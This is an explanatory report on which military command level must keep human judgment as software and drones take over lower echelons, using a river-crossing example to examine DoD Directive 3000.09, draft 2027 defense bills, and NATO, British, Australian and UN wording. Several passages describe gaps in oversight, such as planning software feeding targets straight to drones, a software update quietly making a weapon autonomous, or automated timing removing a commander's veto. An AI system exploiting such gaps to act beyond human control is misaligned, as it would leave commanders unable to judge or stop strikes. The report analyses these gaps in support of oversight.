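# Which command level must keep human judgment when autonomy fills the levels below

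## Command levels, staffs and three ways to automate them

In an army's chain of command, each commander takes orders from the level, or echelon, above and gives orders to the one below. Software can now take on work at several echelons at once, such as flying drones, driving robots ahead of infantry squads and drafting the plans that a battalion's officers would otherwise write. If an army gave all of that work to software, the lowest-ranking person exercising judgment would be further up the chain. How far up can that person be, and what must he or she still decide?

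In this example, a corps is attacking eastward and has to cross a river. One of its divisions orders a brigade of about 3,000 soldiers to seize a crossing site and hold the far bank while engineers build a bridge for everyone else. The brigade can cross at a northern site, which has good roads and an alert enemy, or at a southern one, which has soft banks and few defenders. A town stands on the far bank. Its hospital still has patients, and the enemy has parked armoured vehicles about 200 metres from it.

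### Who decides what at the river

The U.S. Army's *Corps and Division Operations* lists a squad at 8 to 16 soldiers and a corps at 20,000 to 40,000, with five levels between them. Each level makes its own choices about the crossing.

| Level | Soldiers | Leader | Choices at the river | Looks ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squad | 8–16 | Staff sergeant | Whether the man on the bank is aiming or surrendering | Seconds to minutes |
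| Platoon | 16–44 | Lieutenant | Which vehicles to strike, and with what | Minutes to an hour |
| Company | 60–200 | Captain | Which ground to take on the far bank, where to put drones and mortars | Hours |
| Battalion | 300–1,000 | Lieutenant colonel | Which company crosses first and where each one lands | About a day |
| Brigade | 1,500–3,200 | Colonel | Which site and what hour, which battalion leads, whether anyone may fire near the hospital, when to call it off | A day or two |
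| Division | 10,000–16,000 | Major general | Which brigade crosses, on which night, with how much artillery and bridging | Several days |
| Corps | 20,000–40,000 | Lieutenant general | Whether to cross here at all, and whether to strike air-defence radars far behind the river | Days to weeks |

Real units vary in size. *Modern Military Force Structures*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, puts a battalion at about 400 soldiers. The time spans are even more approximate, and they shrink when the fighting speeds up. But *Mission Command* (2019), the U.S. Army's doctrine manual on command, does say that commanders at higher levels should spend more of their time on future operations and give broader guidance.

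In a division's headquarters, one cell of officers controls the current fight, another prepares the next one, and a third plans what comes after that, according to the U.S. Army's *Staff Processes in LSCO Part III* (2026), a paper on planning for large-scale combat. The paper's example is the 9th Infantry Division in Normandy, which passed through another division's lines on June 14, 1944. It held bridgeheads over the Douve River by June 16, reached the west coast of the peninsula on June 18 and turned north to attack Cherbourg on June 19. Planners who waited for the river crossing to end would have had nothing ready for Cherbourg. Today a division's staff needs to request effects such as air strikes 72 to 96 hours ahead, so some of the choices that shape a squad's fight at a river are made three or four days before it gets there.

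Military writers also sort war into levels that match this ladder only loosely. Tactics concerns battles, strategy concerns the aims of the war, and the operational level joins the two by arranging battles into a campaign. The Army now splits strategy into a national and a theater part, and according to the U.S. Army's *Operations Change the Army’s Approach to Sustainment*, all four levels are conceptual and have no fixed boundaries. At the river, everything from squad to division is mainly tactical. The corps sits about where tactics meets the operational level, and strategy belongs to the headquarters and governments above it. Without purpose from above, tactical operations "devolve into a series of disconnected and unfocused actions", according to the U.S. Army's *Operations* (2022). Tactical choices can also affect the levels above. If a lieutenant's platoon hits the hospital, a head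 of government may have to answer for it.

That is one reason the hospital appears in the colonel's row rather than the lieutenant's. The U.S. Army treats legal and ethical ambiguity as a reason for tighter control, and it wants the higher commander to deal with ethical risk as far as possible before it reaches subordinates. It also says river crossings call for more centralised control, because many units have to act together in a short time. In a pursuit, by contrast, captains and lieutenants would make more of the choices.

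### Commander and staff

Only the commander holds authority. The Army's rule is that "an individual person commands, not an organization or a headquarters", and that person's authority comes by law from rank and assignment. A commander who delegates authority to subordinates remains responsible for what they do with it. If a colonel lets a captain pick the landing point and the captain picks badly, the captain answers to the colonel, and the colonel still answers to the general.

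The staff gathers information, drafts plans and writes orders. William Slim, the British field marshal who commanded in Burma in the Second World War, recalled that dozens of orders had gone out in his name but that he had never written a whole one himself, because he had people who did it better. He always drafted the paragraph that stated what he meant to achieve.

Some division headquarters have more than 580 authorised posts, but the standard cell for planning beyond the next fight has only nine people, and the cell for the next fight has five. Battalion staffs often consist of young and inexperienced officers, according to Scott (2024) in *Building a Unit Planning Standard Operating Procedure (PSOP)*. Pitts (2025), in *Planning*, describes an airborne battalion in Germany rehearsing a night attack in which four companies had to use the same route. At the end, a company commander asked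 who went first, and nobody had decided. Any fair test of planning software has to compare it with staffs like this one, not with an ideal staff.

Slim's paragraph is what the US Army calls the commander's intent. It states the purpose of an operation and the situation that should exist when it ends. Commanders write it themselves, it should rarely be longer than a short paragraph, and soldiers two levels down should be able to remember it. For the crossing it might read: "Hold the far bank by first light so that the division can pass through before the enemy's reserves arrive. The road matters more than the town." A captain who finds the landing point mined can then move to another one without asking, because he knows the colonel wants the road.

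Intent makes possible mission command, the practice of telling subordinates what to achieve and letting them decide how. The idea comes from the nineteenth-century Prussian army, whose reformers saw that officers in the field often understood a battle better than the general staff did. The US Army gives much the same reason today, that no one person knows enough to make every important decision in combat or could keep up with them all. When orders no longer fit the situation, subordinates have a duty, not just permission, to act on the intent instead. The doctrine deliberately spreads judgment through the whole chain of command, so an army that automates a level has to say what will happen to the judgment that level used to supply.

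Jensen and Kwon (2025), in *The U.S. Army, Artificial Intelligence, and Mission Command*, think that a soldier could give commander's intent to a swarm of machines much as to a subordinate, by stating the objective, the larger purpose and any limits, provided that the algorithm and the soldier share a set of reference points. This condition is demanding because some of those reference points are unwritten. The captain at the mined landing point knows, for example, that "the road matters more than the town" does not permit flattening the town.

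### Planning in seven steps

Between the general's order and the brigade's own order lies the military decision-making process, or MDMP. Its seven steps, in the sequence on the cover of the U.S. Army's *Staff Organization and Operations*, look like this at the river:

1. Receipt of mission. The division's order arrives, and the staff collects maps, reports and earlier guidance.
2. Mission analysis. The staff works out what the order requires, what forces and time the brigade has, and what nobody knows yet.
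3. Course of action development. The staff drafts candidate plans, such as crossing in the north behind smoke, or feinting in the north and crossing in the south.
4. Course of action analysis. The staff plays each plan through against the enemy's likely responses.
5. Course of action comparison. The staff weighs the plans against one another on criteria such as speed and expected losses.
6. Course of action approval. The colonel chooses one, amends it or sends the staff back to work.
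7. Orders production. The staff writes the order and sends it to the battalions.

The colonel's guidance and intent shape the process from early on, and the formal decision comes in the sixth step, but most of the work is in the other steps. Mission analysis alone has at least 18 substeps, according to a critique published by NDU Press (2018). The U.S. Army handbook *Military Decisionmaking Process* says that a properly manned division planning cell needs about two days for the whole sequence and that units short of time often skip steps. In *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process*, Gallitelli (2025) notes that human staffs can usually weigh only two or three courses of action. COA-GPT, an experimental Army program, can generate dozens, each within seconds. The time planning takes and the few options staffs can consider help explain why armies want an automated planner.

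### Assistant, staff or commander

Software can assist a staff by giving people better drafts to work from, while they still do every job they did before. In a scene Jensen and Kwon set in 2028, algorithms suggest where an infantry company might trap the enemy, platoon leaders refine the suggestions, and the captain assigns the ground.

Software can also replace a staff and leave the commander in place. The same program may assist a staff or replace it, depending on how the army organises itself around it. COA-GPT is an assistant if six officers check its output, but it replaces them if they have gone and the colonel reads that output alone. The colonel then still makes every formal decision, but without the people who would have argued. The U.S. Army sees a benefit in handing a division's plan from one cell to another, because the officers who receive it ask questions that its drafters,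 after days with the same problem, no longer think to ask. A colonel with an automated staff would have to raise those questions personally or find a second program to generate them.

Finally, software can replace the commander of a level. The brigade's order would reach a battalion where no person holds authority, and software would decide which company goes first and what to do if the landing point turns out to be mined. An autonomous formation is a group of uncrewed systems that coordinates and acts as a unit in this way, within limits a commander has set.

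The US Army's first robot platoon was far from that. *Human-Machine Integration* (Young and Winstead, 2025) describes 18 infantry soldiers with drones, robot dogs and armed ground vehicles, most of them remotely controlled. Each of the three armed vehicles needed two soldiers, one to operate it and one to lead the team and fire the gun. The platoon leader decided where every machine went, following guidance from a company or battalion commander. The machines were meant to make first contact with the enemy, and the whole chain of command above them was human.

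When software replaces a commander, accountability passes to the nearest person above, because software cannot be held accountable for its use of delegated authority as a human subordinate can. By the Army's figures, a brigade of three battalions contains 9 to 15 companies, 27 to 75 platoons and 54 to 300 squads. If software took over every level below the colonel, it would displace between 93 and 393 leaders, each of whom would have made judgments at the river. One colonel cannot make all of those judgments, so software would make most of them within boundaries the colonel set beforehand. People disagree sharply about whether setting those boundaries counts as judging.

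### Why "in the loop" does not settle it

The usual terms for human control help little here. A person is "in the loop" if the system needs their approval for each action, "on the loop" if they can watch the system and stop it, and "out of the loop" if they take no part once it is running. Simonetti and Tripodi (2020), in *Automation and the Future of Command and Control*, apply the idea to a cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. They expect deciding to still need a human "on the loop" while machines speed up the other phases.

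Each phrase describes a single decision, and the crossing involves hundreds. Suppose the colonel approves the plan, a major watches software redirect the battalions and can halt it, and the drones pick their own vehicles with nobody watching. A human is in the loop for the plan but not for the drones, and an army could truthfully say it has a human in the loop without mentioning the drones.

The decisions also depend on one another. If planning software has drawn the drones' search area across the hospital district, an operator who approves every strike is choosing among targets inside that area. The operator is in the loop but may never get to ask whether anyone should be firing there. The colonel could have asked, but only if the danger was visible in the plan he approved. The same difficulty applies to official wordings such as "appropriate levels of human judgment", the standard in the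 US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, and to the scales on which allied militaries grade autonomy.

Decisions can also move up to senior levels without anyone planning it. Simonetti and Tripodi warn that when a distant headquarters sees the same live picture as a squad, senior leaders may start to move units like chess pieces, bypass their own staffs and crowd out the commanders below. Their warning is about human leaders who take on too much, but automating the lower levels could have a similar result, since the people still deciding would again be senior and far from the fighting.

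People disagree about where human judgment is needed. Some want a person to judge every strike on the far bank, even if the drones could act faster without one. Others think the commander of an autonomous formation decides enough by setting its targets, area and time limits before releasing it. A third group would give software most of the staff work at every level, as long as a commander still chooses the plan. A fourth wants human judgment most at division, corps and above, where a strike on the wrong radar could widen the war.

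## What US policy requires: DoD Directive 3000.09 and the bills in Congress

The Pentagon issued its main rule on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, in 2012 and replaced it in January 2023. The current version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), governs how the armed forces design, buy, test and use weapons that choose their own targets or help a person choose them. It does not ban such weapons, even ones that target people, and it does not specify which commander must exercise judgment.

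### Which weapons count as autonomous

The department classifies a weapon by who selects its targets. It defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". Some of these weapons are operator-supervised, which means a person can stop them before they do unacceptable damage, but they still count as autonomous because they need nobody's approval to fire. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected, individually or as a "specific target group".

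In a semi-autonomous weapon, only the choice of target has to stay with the operator. The software can find, track and identify possible targets, point them out to the operator, rank the ones the operator selects and choose when to fire.

The department first defined "specific target group" in 2023. The term covers a particular formation of enemy tanks but not every tank of a given model. Paul Scharre, who led the group that drafted the 2012 directive, considers this the most significant clarification in the new one, which he reviews clause by clause in *NOTEWORTHY* (Scharre, 2023). At the river, an operator who sends drones against the armoured vehicles parked near the hospital is using a semi-autonomous weapon. If the operator instead tells the drones to destroy any tank of a given model on the far bank, the weapon is autonomous.

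| At the river | Class under the directive | Senior review? |
|---|---|---|
| A soldier picks one parked vehicle and fires a homing missile at it | Semi-autonomous | No |
| An operator picks one tank column, and drones time their attacks on its vehicles | Semi-autonomous | No |
| A gun on a crewed vehicle shoots down a burst of incoming rockets, and a soldier can stop it | Operator-supervised autonomous | No |
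| A gun on a robot vehicle defends it against enemy vehicles, and a soldier can stop it | Operator-supervised autonomous | No |
| A jammer finds and jams enemy radars by itself | Autonomous, non-lethal and non-kinetic | No |
| Drones search the far bank for any tank of one model | Autonomous | Yes, before development and again before fielding |
| Drones search the far bank for enemy soldiers | Autonomous | Yes, before development and again before fielding |
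| Software writes the brigade's plan | Not a weapon | The directive does not apply |

Tan (2026) argues in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that the definitions need an update because people still cannot agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

Under the directive, designers must build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". "Levels" here means amounts of judgment, not levels of command. The glossary defines an operator as a person who operates a platform or weapon system, but it does not define "appropriate" or "commander".

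So the standard names no echelon. The captain, the colonel and the general at the river are all commanders. Among commanders, the directive assigns specific duties for using these weapons only to the combatant commanders, the four-star officers who run US forces across a region such as Europe. They must keep each weapon within the uses that the Pentagon has approved. An army that replaced every captain and lieutenant colonel in the brigade with software but kept the colonel would break no rule about echelons, because the directive contains none. Reviewers might still object that one colonel could not supply enough judgment for so many weapons, but they would have to decide that themselves.

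Judgment in this sense is different from manual control. The department applies the same clause to autonomous weapons, which by definition pick targets after a person has switched them on. Much of the judgment about those weapons has to come earlier, when someone decides whether to use them, where, for how long and against what. The weapon must finish its attacks within a time and an area consistent with what its commander and operator intended, or else stop or get further input from an operator. The 2012 text limited only the time. Scharre reads the new wording as ruling out any weapon without bounds in time and geography.

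Manual control can also involve very little judgment. Someone who steers a drone by joystick all the way to its target without knowing about the hospital fully controls the weapon but is poorly placed to judge the strike.

Critics usually object that the standard is undefined. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) notes that "appropriate levels" has lacked a clear definition since the department adopted it. A colonel who checks every vehicle before a strike could claim to meet the standard, but so could one who draws a box on a map and releases the drones for two hours without supervising them. Campaigners for meaningful human control want a rule that distinguishes between these cases.

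Defenders of the wording can reply that a fixed rule would fit few weapons. The Navy's Aegis and the Army's Patriot, which both shoot down incoming missiles, have modes with different amounts of autonomy. If a rule required a person to approve each target, their crews could not use the automatic modes against a salvo too fast for anyone to approve each shot. A rule loose enough for missiles over open sea would be far too loose for drones hunting vehicles beside a hospital. Scharre also calls the flexible phrase a centerpiece of the US position in the United Nations talks on autonomous weapons.

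This reply is right that the amount of judgment has to vary with the weapon and the place, but it is much less convincing about who should supply that judgment. The department already sorts weapons into classes to decide which need senior review, and it could use similar classes to decide which need a captain's approval and which need a colonel's.

### Tests, senior review and waivers

Much of the directive is about testing. Testers must try each weapon in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts and takes countermeasures, and look for unexpected behaviour. When engineers change the software, testers must check that its safety features still work. The operator's screen must clearly show which actions the person performs and which the system performs.

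The 2012 directive required these measures to "ensure" that weapons worked as expected, while the 2023 version requires "sufficient confidence", which Scharre calls a softer requirement. The 2023 text also explains that minimising failures means reducing unintended attacks to acceptable levels while still achieving the mission, so the department does not expect to eliminate them. Much of this work falls to the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, an office whose budget the Pentagon has proposed to cut by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association.

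Autonomous weapons outside the exempt classes also need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both approvals. The third official is the under secretary for research and engineering before development and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment before fielding. The officials must verify that commanders and operators can exercise appropriate judgment, that the weapon stays within its limits, and that its design and planned use account for the risk to anyone who is not a target. Each weapon also needs a legal review. In practice, Pentagon officials decide what "appropriate" means for a new weapon, possibly years before any colonel uses it in the field.

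Weapons exempt from this review must still follow the other rules on judgment, testing and law, but the exemption now covers more weapons. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) let supervised weapons skip the review only if they defended crewed platforms or manned installations. Since 2023, they can also skip it when defending uncrewed vehicles, as long as they fire only at equipment and not at people. Scharre points out that this newer exemption does not limit the weapon to intercepting sudden or massed attacks, as the exemption for crewed platforms does. More weapons could qualify as an army sends more robots to the front.

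The older text also barred a semi-autonomous weapon on an unmanned platform from choosing new targets when communications failed. The department left that sentence out in 2023. A drone built to choose its own targets after losing contact would now have an autonomous mode, so it would normally need the senior review, which is demanding but possible to pass.

In an urgent military need, the deputy secretary of defense can waive the review entirely. Any one of the officials involved may request a waiver, whereas the 2012 wording listed them jointly. The 2012 waiver could not remove the legal review. The 2023 waiver has no such exception, but a separate clause, unaffected by the waiver, requires the armed services to review the legality of weapons they acquire. The judgment clause also stays in force, but a waiver removes the officials' check on compliance with it.

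### When a planner picks the targets

Directive 3000.09 does not cover tools that only make plans, because it excludes "autonomous or semi-autonomous systems that are not weapon systems." COA-GPT, the experimental program that drafts courses of action, could therefore write the orders for a brigade, a division and a corps without review under the directive. The 2012 version did not list this exclusion, but it also applied only to weapons.

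The colonel would still be bound by the law of war and the rules of engagement. The ethical principles for AI that the department adopted in 2020 also require its personnel to exercise "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and to stay responsible for how they use AI. Those principles are broad, and they do not require three senior officials to approve a planner.

The directive is harder to apply when someone connects the planner to weapons. Suppose the brigade's planner analyzes drone video, finds twelve vehicles on the far bank, ranks them and prepares a list for a group of armed drones. If an operator reads the list and selects the vehicles, the drones are semi-autonomous and need no senior review. The directive covers the drones and the operator's screen, but it sets no minimum time for reviewing the list, so an operator who accepts all twelve vehicles in four seconds has still selected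 them.

If the list goes straight to the drones, the planner cannot count as their operator, because the directive defines an operator as a person. Scharre remarks on this definition, "No need to worry about bots controlling bots!" The drones would be attacking vehicles that no operator had selected, so they would be autonomous weapons and would need the full review. The reviewers would have to consider human judgment in the "envisioned planning and employment processes for the weapon", so they ought to consider the planner too, but they would be approving only the drones.

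A required senior review could easily be missed. The army might buy the drones as semi-autonomous weapons, and two years later a software update might let the planner send them targets directly. That change should trigger a senior review, but someone has to notice that an update to a staff's planning software has made the weapon autonomous. A working group the department set up in 2023 can advise on whether a weapon needs review when a service asks.

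The planning software could also shape the attack without naming a target. For example, it might draw the drones' search area across the hospital district in a plan that the colonel then approves. If the drones are already approved to hunt tanks by themselves, they need no further review. The directive requires them to stay within an area consistent with the commander's intentions, and they meet that requirement because the colonel signed the plan. The directive does not require anyone to test the planning software or make sure that it can explain its choice of area to the colonel.

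The directive therefore covers less at higher levels of command. A platoon's drones can go through years of testing and two rounds of senior approval, but the directive requires neither for the software that decides where a battalion or brigade sends them, even though that software's mistakes can affect far more people.

### What Congress may change

Both chambers of Congress addressed the subject in their 2026 drafts of the annual defense bill for fiscal 2027. They used the 2023 directive as their starting point, and it was still the department's policy that summer.

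A House subcommittee addressed the planner gap directly in May. The House Armed Services Committee's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, as the subcommittee drafted it, would give the secretary of defense a year to revise 3000.09 and to write policy for AI that may "support, recommend, or materially influence operational decisions" about force. The draft lists operational planning, target development, recommendations to attack and weaponeering (matching weapons to targets). The secretary would have to sort systems by mission, autonomy, human involvement and consequence, then set rules for approving, testing, overriding and auditing each category. Those rules could be stricter for a corps's planner than for a company's, but the draft does not require this, and it names no echelon either. The subcommittee also wants more of this software. Its accompanying report includes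 an item headed "Accelerating Agentic Artificial Intelligence for Joint Planning and Decision Advantage", where "agentic" refers to AI that carries out multi-step tasks by itself.

The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its own version on June 10. It largely follows a bill by the Democratic senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed, which the committee's Republican majority accepted, according to the Arms Control Association. It also includes much of a proposal from Senator Mark Kelly, who introduced the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* on June 4.

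The committee keeps the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" but changes the verb. The 2023 directive obliges designers to allow judgment, while the Senate text would oblige the department to "ensure personnel exercise" it. On that wording, it would no longer be enough to give the colonel a stop button that nobody ever has time to use. Commanders and operators would also have to be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". The committee spells out some of what this takes:

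- people must be able to supervise the system, with enough monitoring data to do so;
- they must have a way to intervene or end an attack, and fail-safes that let them take manual control;
- the system must keep records of the data and logic behind its choice of targets.

A central repository would collect failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. After a strike on the hospital, investigators could use these records to see why the drones chose a given vehicle. They might also be able to trace the search area back to the planner, depending on how broadly the department read the law. Breaking Defense's *SASC's $1.14T defense policy bill creates combatant command for drones* (2026) describes the provisions as covering the review of both autonomous weapons and AI, with a list of prohibited uses.

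The committee still supports autonomy. It urges the department to "maximize uses" of the technology, and its bill would create a new command for robotic and autonomous systems. The committee also shows some concern about how automation may affect the people who remain. The table of contents of its bill, Bill Sponsor's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026), lists an assessment of how AI affects soldiers' skills and readiness.

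The committee's one fixed limit would prohibit the use of autonomy or AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". Members of both parties had sought such a ban in 2023. The limit reserves a particular decision for people, which the directive avoids doing. A fixed rule is easier to write here because the decision is rare and its consequences are enormous, so the rule does not have to fit hundreds of different weapons. But the limit has a gap much like the one for planners. The Arms Control Association points out that the text does not prohibit AI from helping to choose nuclear targets, which Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed banning in a separate bill on June 2. A president might make the launch decision personally and still be choosing from options that software had prepared.

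Putting the review process in a statute would also make it harder to undo, because the Defense Department would need Congress to remove it. A deputy secretary of defense approved the 2023 directive, and the department can rewrite it without asking Congress.

The bill met opposition for reasons that had little to do with AI. On July 14 a Senate vote to take it up, which needed 60 votes, failed by 50 to 46, according to LegiScan's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). Democrats were protesting against the war in Iran. The House passed its own version on July 22 by 216 to 212, and Lee's *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill* (2026) reports that House leaders had also arranged to attach a disputed bill on voter identification. The full Senate had still not passed a version by mid-October, when Cooper and Burke's *Important Asia Provisions in the House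 and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (2026) compared the House-passed bill with the Senate committee's draft. At that point neither the Senate's rules on human responsibility nor the House subcommittee's answer to the planner gap had become law.

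## How NATO and allied frameworks grade autonomy and assign control

Directive 3000.09 classifies weapons but does not mention command levels. America's allies have written rules on what people must do when armed forces use AI, and engineers have long used scales that grade how independently a machine works. Almost none of these mention command levels either. The main exception is a 2012 report to the Pentagon, which advised the department to stop using the scales and look at who does which work at each level.

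### Ten levels for one machine

The best-known scale comes from Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, who studied remotely operated undersea vehicles at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in the 1970s. It has ten levels. At the first, the person does everything. At the second, the computer offers a full set of options, at the third a short list, and at the fourth a single suggestion. At the fifth, it carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and at the sixth, it goes ahead unless the person vetoes it in time. At the seventh, it acts and then informs the person. At the eighth, it informs the person only when asked, and at the ninth, only if its own program calls for it. At the tenth, it ignores the person.

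A planning system that gives the colonel three courses of action to choose from is therefore at level three. In 2000 Sheridan, Raja Parasuraman and Christopher Wickens refined the idea by grading four functions separately: gathering information, analysing it, choosing what to do and doing it. The same system could score high for gathering and analysing reports but low for choosing, because the colonel still picks the plan.

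Both schemes describe a person working with a machine, but an army that automated several levels would also have machines working on each other's output. Suppose that at the river the division's planning software proposes a plan and the general approves it, which is level five. The brigade's planning software can move the crossing to the southern site unless the colonel objects within ten minutes, which is level six. The battalion's software sends the companies forward and informs the lieutenant colonel afterwards, which is level seven. An operator approves every drone strike, so the drones are at level five. The average is 5.75, which doesn't describe how any of these decisions is made.

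Listing the four numbers separately would not help much. If the battalion's software acts as soon as the brigade's planner posts the new site, the companies may reach the southern bank before the colonel's ten minutes are up. The colonel would still have a veto, but using it would mean turning a battalion around within sight of the enemy. The planner is at level six whether or not the battalion waits. It would also be at level six if the colonel had ten minutes to object to a new mortar position, because the scale measures how a person and a computer share a decision, not what the decision affects.

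### The Defense Science Board and the "cognitive echelon"

The Defense Science Board gives the US secretary of defense independent advice. Its report *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012) recommended that the department stop using "levels of autonomy", after a task force had reviewed many Pentagon-funded studies of them. The task force wanted more autonomy, and it thought the armed services were wasting time and money on competing definitions of the word.

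The task force first objected that a machine is rarely at one level. A drone may fly itself between waypoints while a person decides where to point the camera, so it is at two levels at once, and the division of work changes again when it lands. The task force also blamed the scales for bad designs. Developers who treated the levels as milestones added functions to the machine and neglected the screens and tools that let operators and commanders see whether it was doing what they wanted. Such systems were brittle and needed extra people whenever something unexpected happened. In the task force's view, Sheridan had offered a vocabulary for how a person and a machine share work at a given moment, and others had misread it as a road map for development.

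Under the replacement, designers start with the mental work in a mission and decide explicitly which tasks go to people, which to computers and which the two share. They then examine that division for each user and mission phase, along with its side effects.

The Defense Science Board called the first of these the cognitive echelon view. It distinguishes users by how much each one controls:

- The operator of a vehicle or sensor handles movement, sensors, communications and the state of the machine.
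- The section or team leader plans the mission, changes the plan and gets several vehicles to work together.
- The mission commander, or an executive officer, assesses the wider situation, chooses among plans and handles contingencies.

At the river these might be a soldier flying one drone over the far bank, a lieutenant with six drones, and the captain or lieutenant colonel they both work for. Software could take over or share any of the functions. In 2012 the services used autonomy mostly for the operator's work. Commanders and their staffs still matched dozens of aircraft to dozens of targets largely by hand. The task force considered this matching a good job for planning software.

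The echelon view also shows coordination problems that the scales cannot express. As the parts of a force become more autonomous, the main problems shift to what the Defense Science Board, in its slides on the report, called "relationships and coordination across roles and echelons". For example, the colonel lost the veto because of the timing between the brigade's planner and the battalion's software. Both worked as designed, so testing either program alone would have missed the problem.

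Viewing a mission by phase allows the division of work between people and software to change along the way. In the early phase, one of people's jobs is to specify what authority they will delegate and within what limits. At the river, commanders could keep most decisions during the days of planning, give software more freedom for the twenty minutes when the boats are on the water, and take the decisions back when the first troops reach the town.

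The third view covers five trade-offs, and two of them bear directly on automated staffs. Software tuned to the expected situation copes worse with surprises, and an efficient planner may keep following a plan after the assumptions behind it have failed. The other three concern central against local decisions, close-up against wide views, and short-term against long-term goals. The task force illustrated the trade-offs with the Predator drone, whose video required 30 percent more analysts although only 5 percent of its data reached soldiers on foot. Demand for round-the-clock drone patrols had also grown from an expected 20 to 85, and each patrol often needed 170 people to support it. Automating one job had created others elsewhere, so an army that expects software to shrink its staffs should check whether the work disappears or moves to another headquarters.

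Another warning sign on the task force's list is that groups shift risk or blame for the machine across units and echelons. This matters when software fills the lower levels. After a strike on the hospital, the battalion could blame the brigade's planner, and the brigade could blame the battalion's drones.

Still, the framework does not specify who must judge. Its echelons run from a drone's operator to the mission commander, so it does not distinguish between a brigade, a division and a corps. It also reserves no function for people. The task force was confident that humans supervise every system "to some degree", but it left the degree to designers. An army could carefully fill in the framework for the whole crossing and still assign every function but one to software.

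The Defense Science Board's 2012 report seems to have influenced research more than rules. Bornstein (2015) repeated the recommendation near the start of *DoD Autonomy Roadmap*, a briefing to industry on the work of the Autonomy Community of Interest, the Pentagon research group he led. The task force's research priorities also shaped the group's list of technologies. When the Board returned to autonomy in 2016, it focused mainly on trust and the barriers to using autonomous systems in operations. Directive 3000.09, which the department issued a few months after the 2012 report, did not use the echelon view.

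### What NATO, Britain and Australia ask of commanders

Allied governments have mostly settled on short phrases about human responsibility. A 2026 article on The Cove, the Australian Army's site for professional discussion, lists several of them. NATO's principles for the responsible use of AI, adopted in October 2021 and revised in July 2024, call for "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and add that "clear human responsibility shall apply".

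The first of those phrases also appears in the Pentagon's 2020 AI principles. NATO's principles concern AI in general, so unlike the US directive on weapons, they cover a brigade's planning software as well as its drones. But "levels" again means amounts, and the principles do not tie responsibility to any headquarters. NATO's wording would not clearly rule out software running a whole battalion if the colonel above it accepted responsibility for everything it did.

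Britain's Ministry of Defence requires "appropriate human oversight" in the November 2024 version of Joint Service Publication 936. Its related policy, *Ambitious, safe, responsible*, refers to "meaningful human control" exercised "through context-appropriate human involvement". Campaigners usually take meaningful human control to mean control over individual attacks, but the British wording lets the amount of involvement vary with the context, which brings it close to the American standard.

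Under a flexible rule of this kind, the colonel could decide on a strike near the hospital, and the lieutenant could decide on a strike against a lone vehicle in a field. But the phrase does not specify who assesses the context. If the colonel does, the colonel also decides how much of their own involvement is enough.

Australia has not gone as far. Its defence AI policy of March 2026 requires that uses of AI be lawful, follow a set of values and have proportionate controls. The Cove article argues that this still leaves a commander without a working standard. In its example, a partner country's software recommends a target, and the commander asks, "Are we operating to their standard or ours?" The commander has ninety seconds to authorise the strike, thirty of which go to the legal adviser, and has never met the analysts who spent sixteen hours studying the target.

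According to the article, Australian officers in a coalition work to whichever standard the partner has built into the targeting tool. At the river, an Australian brigade might serve under an American division and use the division's software. Its colonel would answer to Australian law for a strike list whose thresholds someone in an American programme office had chosen. In a coalition, an important part of the judgment can therefore move outside a country's chain of command even if its organisation chart stays the same.

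Under the proposal, Australia would publish a matrix that sets a standard for each combination of targeting phase, tempo and AI role. With five phases, three tempos and three roles, it would have 45 cells. Command level is not one of the dimensions, so the same standard would apply to a lieutenant and a general facing the same kind of decision.

The article also suggests that units try a "second pair of eyes" rule, under which a strike recommended by software would need a second person's agreement if, for example, the risk to civilians passed a threshold. Each unit would write down that person's rank and role and the longest delay the check may cause. Unlike NATO's principles and the British formulas, this would assign a particular judgment to a particular rank. But the check would take time that a commander with ninety seconds hardly has, and neighbouring brigades could choose different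 ranks for the same decision.

### The chain of command in the UN talks

Since the 2010s, governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 parties that restricts arms such as blinding lasers. Most of these discussions take place in a Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS). In 2019 the group annexed guiding principles to its report, according to a UN transcript of remarks by its chair. One principle is that states should ensure accountability by operating such weapons within a responsible chain of human command and control.

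That wording comes closer to the subject of command levels than the allied phrases do, and states have kept building on it. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the draft as it stood on December 18 of that year, would require "context-appropriate human judgement and control". States should provide it in several ways:

- A responsible chain of command operates the weapon, and a human assesses the legal obligations.
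- Those responsible for using the weapon can adequately anticipate and control its effects, partly through limits on targets, time, area and the number of attacks.
- The weapon cannot significantly change its own mission parameters without human intervention.
- People can deactivate it in time, or it can deactivate or destroy itself.

Under the draft, states would also train everyone in the responsible chain of command, give them interfaces they can understand, and try to prevent automation bias, the habit of accepting a machine's output despite reasons to doubt it.

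A "chain of human command" can be read strictly or loosely. On the strict reading, every link must be a person, so an army that replaced its captains and lieutenant colonels with software would not comply. On the loose reading, one person anywhere above the weapon is enough, so a general directing hundreds of drones through a software planner would comply. The draft calls for an assessment by "a human" without specifying a rank, which fits the loose reading better.

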